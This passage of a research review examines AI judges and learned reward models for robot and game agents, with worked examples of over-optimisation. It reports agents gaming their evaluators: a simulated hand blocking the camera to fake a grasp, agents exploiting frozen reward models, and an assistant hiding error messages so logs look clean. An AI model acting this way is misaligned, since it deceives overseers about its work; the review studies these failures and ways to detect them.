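*TOPReward* (2026) tested AI judges on 279 robot episodes, 150 successes and 129 failures. Its method uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, such as "Yes" when the question is whether the robot has completed the task, rather than a score the model writes. The probabilities distinguish a 95% "Yes" from a 55% "Yes", which would look the same as written answers.

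The table reports ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | How it scores an episode | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | Answer probabilities | 0.965 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | Answer probabilities | 0.939 |
| Robometer, 4 billion | Trained to detect success | 0.930 |
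| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | GVL, which checks whether estimated progress rises over time | 0.728 |

How researchers question a model evidently matters a great deal. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did badly with one method and very well with another. With answer probabilities, it did about as well as Robometer, although it had no special training for the job. Robometer learned from progress labels on individual frames and from preferences between whole attempts (*RoboJev*, 2026).

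Special training helped more in *RoboReward* (2026), which measured how far each model's progress score for an episode was from the correct one. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter model had the smallest average error. GPT-5 mini's error was 4% larger, GPT-5's was 22% larger and Gemini 3 Pro's was 28% larger. A newer or bigger general model wasn't necessarily a better judge, since GPT-5 mini also beat GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. However, the researchers built both the winning model and the benchmark, and all the general models date from 2025.

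Both tests covered judgements of whole episodes. No evaluator in Liang and colleagues' test could reliably detect setbacks, so an AI model may be good at replacing human verdicts on whole episodes but poor at replacing the marks that Playhouse raters placed.

A robot may not learn much from an AI judge even if the judge agrees with the labels. TOPReward used its scores to decide how strongly a real robot arm should imitate each recording. Out of 10 attempts, with partial credit, the arm scored 3 at putting a toy car in a box, compared with 2 for ordinary behavioural cloning. At stacking cubes it scored 2.33, compared with 1. Both results favour the AI judge, but a difference of about one attempt in ten could easily be luck. RoboJev released its success detector without testing it in policy training.

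### Should AI models replace human judges?

The obvious argument for AI judges is that human judgement is slow and expensive, as it was in BASALT and the Playhouse. A model can score videos at any hour, and researchers can run many copies of it, but running it still costs money. 24sata puts the cost of repeating the *Minecraft* run at about $1,620, or $15 an hour for each agent, about twice the US minimum wage. Those agents spent the time planning and writing thousands of programs, though, so scoring a short video once should cost far less.

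AI models can also do work that would be too expensive to hire people for. DeepMind replayed recordings of human task setters in the Playhouse because it couldn't put a live person in each of thousands of practice rooms. Gemini can set tasks in all of those rooms and respond to what the agent does.

The third argument is that one AI judge can score many kinds of task. The Playhouse reward model covered only one simulated house, and HIL-SERL needed a new classifier for every task. DeepMind's Gemini judge scored menu use in a Viking game and walks through generated cities, with only a small set of human comparisons. This argument is probably the strongest of the three, because a judge that has to be rebuilt for each task is of little use to an agent that people can ask for anything.

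Against this, AI judges misread videos, and their errors do the most damage when the agent is weak. Suppose a judge passes 90% of real successes and also passes 10% of failures. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the share of passed attempts that really succeeded is

$$
\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}
$$

| Agent's success rate | Passed attempts that really succeeded |
|---|---|
| 5% | 32% |
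| 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 97% |

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time would get most of its rewards for failures. Human judges with the same error rates would cause the same problem, so it is a reason to prefer them only if they are more accurate. A stricter threshold for passing an attempt can help. If the judge passed only 60% of successes but just 1% of failures, 76% of this agent's passed attempts would be real successes. The threshold is easy to adjust when the judge gives a graded score, but researchers need human labels to know where to set it.

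The errors may also be worse than random, because the judge and the agent can share them. SIMA 2, its task setter and its judge are all Gemini models. If Gemini mistakes a water trough for a rain collector, the agent may walk to the trough and the judge may give it full marks. Suppose the agent picks the wrong object in 10% of its attempts. A judge that independently made the same mistake 10% of the time would approve the wrong object in 1% of attempts. A judge that shared half of the agent's mistakes would approve it in 5%. Genie 4 could make this worse, since it also uses Gemini models to simulate its worlds.

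DeepMind doesn't report how often this happens, so the worry remains plausible but unmeasured. A fairly simple test would be to have another company's model score the same videos, then have people review the cases where the two models disagree. They would also need to review some cases where the models agree, since models trained on similar internet data may make similar mistakes.

Human judges share blind spots too. The Playhouse raters, for example, tended to fail a row of potted plants because some had fallen over. But when an agent is supposed to help people, their shared standard is at least part of what the agent should learn.

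The most serious objection to the published results is that they often lack an independent check. Training on a judge's scores rewards the agent for exploiting the judge's errors, and researchers can't tell from those scores alone whether it has done so. DeepMind had five people rate each video in its earlier tests, but it didn't report human ratings for the improved agent on the fixed ASKA tasks.

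One solution is to have AI models create the tasks and programs judge the results. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) uses an AI coding agent to build worlds with tasks that software can verify, and to adjust their difficulty to the agent that is learning. *EmbodiedGen V2* (2026) also generates worlds for reinforcement learning. Success rose from 9.7% to 79.8% in simulation and from 21.7% to 75.0% on real robots. The improvement on real robots is much more convincing than a higher score in the simulation used for training. But this approach only works when a program can check whether a request was met, which it can't do for the requests that the Playhouse research began with.

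For those requests, people can check a sample of the AI model's judgements. If they agree with it on 90% of 400 randomly chosen videos, the true rate of agreement is probably between 87% and 93%. At five one-minute ratings per video, the check takes about 33 hours. Researchers would have to repeat it as training changes the agent's behaviour.

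## How agents exploit a learned judge

Training moves an agent towards whatever its judge scores highly, including behaviour scored highly by mistake. Such mistakes are most likely on behaviour unlike anything raters have marked, and the longer reinforcement learning runs, the more likely the agent is to find them.

Up to a point, raising the measured reward improves the agent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *over-optimisation* as the stage after that point, when raising the measured reward lowers the true reward.

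### Choosing the best-scored of many

Suppose an agent tries many ways of putting a duck on a shelf, and training keeps the one with the highest score. The true quality $X$ of each way varies normally around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score $\hat X$ is the true quality plus a random error $Z$ that varies just as much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case, which simplifies here to

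$$
\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)} = \frac{\hat x}{2}
$$

On average, half of the winner's score is real quality and half is error.

We now add a loophole. In one way out of 1,000, the agent presses the duck against the side of the shelf, something no rater has seen it do. The model misclassifies this as putting the duck down and gives it a score of 10, though its true quality is −3. The table shows the winner's average score and true quality, with and without the loophole.

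| Ways tried | Score, random errors only | True quality | Score with the loophole | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | −3.0 |

Random errors in the judge waste half of the search, but the agent still improves. The loophole hardly matters after 10 tries, when the agent has a 1% chance of having found it. After 1,000 tries the chance is 63%, and the average result is worse than choosing at random. The judge's score rises with either kind of error, but it rises faster with the loophole.

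### Frozen reward models in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) saw this happen in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents first imitated an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting 1.7 seconds. The reward model and the agent trained together, so new clips showed what the agent had recently learned to do. In most experiments, software made the comparisons using the game's score, which the agent couldn't see.

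The researchers then took finished reward models from successful runs, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. Although the new agents had a fully trained reward model from the beginning, none did significantly better than the agents that had trained alongside their reward model. The new agents did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where the published curves, one run per game, show the predicted reward rising as the game score collapsed.

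A reward model that had successfully trained one agent was unsafe to reuse for the next, probably because it had learned from the first agent's behaviour and the new agent found loopholes the first had never used. When the reward model and agent trained together, clips showing a loophole soon appeared and got bad labels. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score drop temporarily in those runs, especially when labels were noisy, but they found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

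### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured the whole curve, though in language models rather than agents that move. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each of the smaller models.

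They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

$$
R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)
$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the reward rises and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. According to this formula, the true reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back where it started at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is 2.7 times as far. An agent can therefore be well past its best and still be better than it was before training.

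The researchers also studied a simpler method, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They fitted a similar formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they could withstand more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were barely better than chance. Making the language model larger did not make over-optimisation worse. If the same is true of the Playhouse agents, which were scaled up together with their reward models, the larger reward models may have kept the larger agents from over-optimising.

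The numbers probably don't apply to robots, but the Atari agents show that the basic problem does. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports that later work found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model, so robot policies trained by direct preference optimisation may show it too.

### When the judge is wrong

In the Atari experiments, the frozen reward models had apparently learned from the software's correct labels, so the loopholes were the reward models' own errors. But even a reward model that predicts its judges perfectly can reward the wrong thing if the judges are wrong.

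The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an article about the same research as Christiano and colleagues' paper. People compared clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People approved of this behavior, and the reward model accurately learned their mistaken judgments.

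Gao and colleagues mention this robot as an example of what their experiment leaves out. They replaced human judges with a substitute whose judgments counted as correct by definition, so the experiment could not include cases where an agent tricks the judge into an error.

You can tell the two faults apart by showing the suspicious behaviour to careful raters. If they reject it, the reward model doesn't match their preferences, and their new labels will help correct it. If they approve, they need to see it from another angle, because more labels from the original camera would only reinforce the reward model's error.

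People can give misleading labels even when they can see everything. In some of Ibarz and colleagues' games, the human judge preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. The researchers say this created "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating the same behaviour without making progress.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when people judge an agent on incomplete information. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can add a command that hides error messages. A person then reads the log. If it shows no errors, the person doesn't know whether the assistant skipped a step or hid a failure. If the person is too trusting, training teaches the assistant to hide its failures.

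Let $G$ be the true value of an episode and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value that the evaluator expects after seeing only part of it. The evaluator can make two kinds of error:

$$
E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})
$$

$E^+$ is how much they overestimate the episode, and $E^-$ is how much they underestimate it. Lang and colleagues use these to define two kinds of bad behaviour, compared with the best possible policy:

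- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent looks better on average, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the agent less, but the agent does worse, because it spends effort on showing its work. The paper compares this to a student who uses a whole weekly meeting to describe last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't actually the best, and the best policy doesn't look the best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these behaviours. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. The result follows from the definitions, since on average

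$$
J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-
$$

where $J$ is how good a policy is and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is how good it looks. The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which means more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

Training reinforces whatever looks good to the evaluator, so an agent can learn "deceptive" behavior without intending to deceive anyone or having any idea of what the evaluator believes.

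### What Playhouse raters could miss

Playhouse raters watched each episode through the solver's view, so the agent controlled the camera. Suppose the agent can either place a duck on a shelf carefully and keep looking at it, or toss the duck there and turn away. The duck stays up 70% of the time when placed carefully and 50% of the time when tossed, but the rater doesn't see the result of the toss and assumes an 80% chance that the duck stayed up. A duck on the shelf scores 1 and a duck on the floor scores −1.

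| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Places the duck carefully and watches it | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tosses the duck and turns away | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Training on this rater's judgements teaches the agent to toss the duck. A more sceptical rater, who assumed that fewer than 70% of unseen ducks stayed up, would teach it to be careful. If raters were very sceptical, the agent might stand looking at each finished job while the setter waited, which would be overjustification.

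Lang and colleagues assume that the agent sees everything, whereas the Playhouse solver saw no more than its raters. The Playhouse is still vulnerable, because the argument above doesn't depend on what the agent can see. The agent can learn that turning away tends to score well without knowing that the duck fell.

DeepMind doesn't report any agent hiding failures from the solver's camera, and the live tests are some evidence against it. The setters judged those tests, and they had their own bodies and views, so they could often see a duck on the floor. They usually judged that the BC+RL agent had succeeded, so hidden failures can't explain much of its success. Setters may still have missed failures in another room, or accepted wrong answers they hadn't checked.

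### Did the Playhouse agent over-optimise?

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model's score, success on scripted probe tasks, and success as judged by people all rose. If the agent had mainly been exploiting the reward model, both measures of success should have fallen or stayed flat. So the training worked, at least up to the point where the researchers tested the agent.

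The paper doesn't show whether more training would have helped or hurt. It plots the reward model's score throughout training, along with success on the scripted task of putting one object next to another, but it reports human judgements only for finished agents. By Gao and colleagues' formula, an agent that has improved could be short of the peak or already past it.

The scripted task is a useful check because a program scores it from the objects' positions, so a misleading camera angle can't affect the result. But it covers only one kind of request. The agent earned similar rewards on practice and held-back episodes, but this is weak evidence against exploitation because the same reward model scored both.

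The tower-building experiment also doesn't show how long a single reward model stays reliable, because the researchers updated the model between the two rounds.

DeepMind could have found out by saving the agent at ten points during training and running each version through the Standardised Test Suite. If each version had attempted all 162 scenarios ten times, people would have had about 16,000 short recordings to judge. That is a lot of work, but much less than collecting the five million marks DeepMind already had.

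### Agents trained on AI judges

An agent can exploit errors in an AI model that scores its attempts directly, with no reward model in between. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a vision-language model with no special training for the job. The model was given the instruction and what the agent had seen so far, and prompted for a yes/no reward. In a task called Assemble-Nut, it often gave a "yes" before the task was finished. An agent trained only on these rewards exploited the false successes and couldn't do the task.

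Training on robot data doesn't remove such errors. *RoboReward* found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics, scored some attempts too high and others too low. It gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and only 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer correctly. In reinforcement learning on a real robot, rewards from the paper's own smaller judge produced better results than Gemini's, but worse results than rewards from people.

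*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language reward models can score the same behaviour differently when the instruction is paraphrased. An agent can't usually choose how people word their requests, so this is more a source of noise than something the agent can exploit. It would still be a problem in the Playhouse, where setters chose their own words.

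Training on an AI judge can also work well. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that success on four real robot tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 practice episodes. The judge had been trained on many examples of failure and of behaviour that didn't match the instruction, so that it would detect setbacks and lack of progress. DeepMind's swapped instructions had a similar purpose. The judge's training may be why the robots learned the tasks instead of exploiting it, but they also had far less time to find loopholes in 200 episodes than they would have had in a simulator.

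### What reduces exploitation

The evidence is strongest for fresh judgements. They made the difference between success and collapse in Ibarz and colleagues' three games. Earlier examples are Cabi and colleagues' robots and Christiano and colleagues' *Pong* agent, which could get stuck in endless rallies without fresh feedback.

Gao and colleagues estimated that covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the true reward by $\beta d \ln k$ compared with a single round. At the distance where a single round would peak, two rounds would give 69% more true reward and four rounds 139% more. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which they didn't test. Fresh judgements don't help if the new raters make the same mistakes as the old ones.

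**Ensembles** average the scores of several reward models. In the duck example, averaging three models with independent random errors would raise the share of real quality in the winner's score from 50% to 75%. If only one of the three gave the loophole a high score, the loophole's average score would drop from 10 to 1.3, too low to win most searches. But models trained on the same labels probably share many of their errors. Christiano and colleagues tried training without an ensemble, but they compared how well agents learned while feedback continued, which doesn't test whether ensembles prevent exploitation. Ibarz and colleagues stopped using an ensemble to choose clips because it worked no better than random choice and slowed training.

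**Penalties for moving away from the starting policy** had the same effect in Gao and colleagues' experiments as stopping training earlier. At a given distance from the starting policy, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A small, targeted change in behavior can also do a lot of harm while adding little KL divergence. If the BC agent turns away after letting go of a duck 10% of the time, and the trained agent does so 90% of the time, the KL divergence for that decision is only 1.8, about the same as from choosing the best of 15 answers from a language model. DeepMind applied its KL penalty only to the decision about when to speak, so the penalty would not have discouraged turning away, though continued imitation might have.

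**Showing judges more** deals with the fault that the other three fixes don't address. OpenAI fixed the grasping problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge, but it gives no measurements. A second view is easy to add in a simulator, though nobody seems to have tested extra cameras for this purpose.

Raters might not need the second view every time. In the duck example, suppose a fixed camera shows them the shelf in a random third of the episodes. Tossing the duck is then worth $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.6 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0 = 0.4$ on average, the same as placing it carefully. If the camera covers more than a third of the episodes, the agent does better by being careful. This works only if the agent can't tell which episodes the camera covers. Lang and colleagues mention a similar idea, mixing laborious judgements based on everything with easier ones based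 on a partial view.

The researchers also tried to correct for the missing information by building the evaluator's beliefs into the reward model. In four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, this produced the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The method requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs about what they can't see, which would be hard to work out for a whole house.

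**A separate final judge** can reveal exploitation, though it doesn't prevent it. The judge has to be independent of the training reward. DeepMind's live setters were, but the Gemini judge in SIMA 2's fixed-task experiment was not. The final judge should also use information that the training judge lacks. In the grasping task, for example, a program could have checked whether the hand was touching the object. Researchers can run such a check throughout training and stop when its results start to fall, even if the reward is still rising.
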